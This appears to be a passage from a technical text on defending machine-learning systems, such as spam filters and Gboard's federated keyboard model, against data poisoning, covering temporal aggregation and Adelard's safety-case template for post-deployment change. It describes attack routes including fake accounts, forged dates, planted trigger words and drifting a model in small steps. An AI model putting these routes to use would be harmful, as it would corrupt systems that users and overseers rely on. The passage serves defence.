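Waiting before training on new data gives the maker time to discover an attack before it affects the model. The delay has to be long enough for users to report odd behaviour or for security staff to find a group of fake accounts. A spam filter that waits 30 days can drop the labels from accounts that its maker has closed in the meantime, but it takes 30 days longer to learn about a new kind of spam.

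*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes temporal aggregation, a provable defence that uses the dates of training data. It describes attacks in terms of time, and its guarantees can hold even if the attacker inserts unlimited data. Deep Partition Aggregation, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote, shows how this is possible if each part is a period of time. With 12 spam filters, each trained on one month's data, an attacker active for only two months can control at most two votes, however many messages they send, but an attacker active all year could control every vote.

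This guarantee depends on trustworthy dates. An e-mail company can record when a message reached its server, but a modified phone can report any date for the text it supposedly trained on. For Gboard, delaying the release of each finished model would be easier. Google could first give the model to a small group and compare it with the older version for a few weeks. It might still miss a planted word that appears only after a rare phrase.

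### Adelard's template for change

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that contain learned components. One template covers changes after deployment, and its top claim is that the system will remain safe. This claim has three parts: the agreed changes are adequate, the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation's arrangements for handling change are adequate.

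The template assumes that people propose a change, assess its impact and agree to it. In federated learning, thousands of phones change the model in each round, and nobody reads those changes. The people responsible can agree only on the procedure: who may take part, how much each phone may contribute, which tests a model must pass, and when training stops. The first part of the argument for a keyboard should therefore be about this procedure.

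For the second part, Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained algorithm performs as well as the old version. These tests alone do not catch slow drift. A manufacturer using the template should add a claim that every version also meets the fixed reference standard, and record the drift example as the defeater that this claim addresses.

The template lists other defeaters that apply here, with possible responses. For changes to a learned component that are hard to control, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest staged releases. For changes that come too often for the organisation's procedures, they suggest continuous monitoring and predefined regions within which parameters may change. For Gboard, Google could limit the total distance between a new model and a trusted reference model. This would stop an attacker from moving the model a long way in small steps, but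 it would also limit legitimate learning. It might not prevent a planted word, which may need only a small change.

Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that not updating can be riskier, for example when the current version has a serious flaw. The third part of the argument should therefore include a way to make urgent updates. An attacker could exploit this process by causing a fault that seems to need an immediate fix, so even urgent updates should have to pass the reference test before release.

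The acceptable risk depends on what the model does. Keyboard users can usually see a bad suggestion and ignore it, so a small chance of a planted word may be tolerable if Google can withdraw the model quickly. If a fleet of cars retrained a model that reads road signs in the same way, a planted error could cause a crash before anyone noticed it. The car maker would do better to collect the new pictures, check them and train each version itself.
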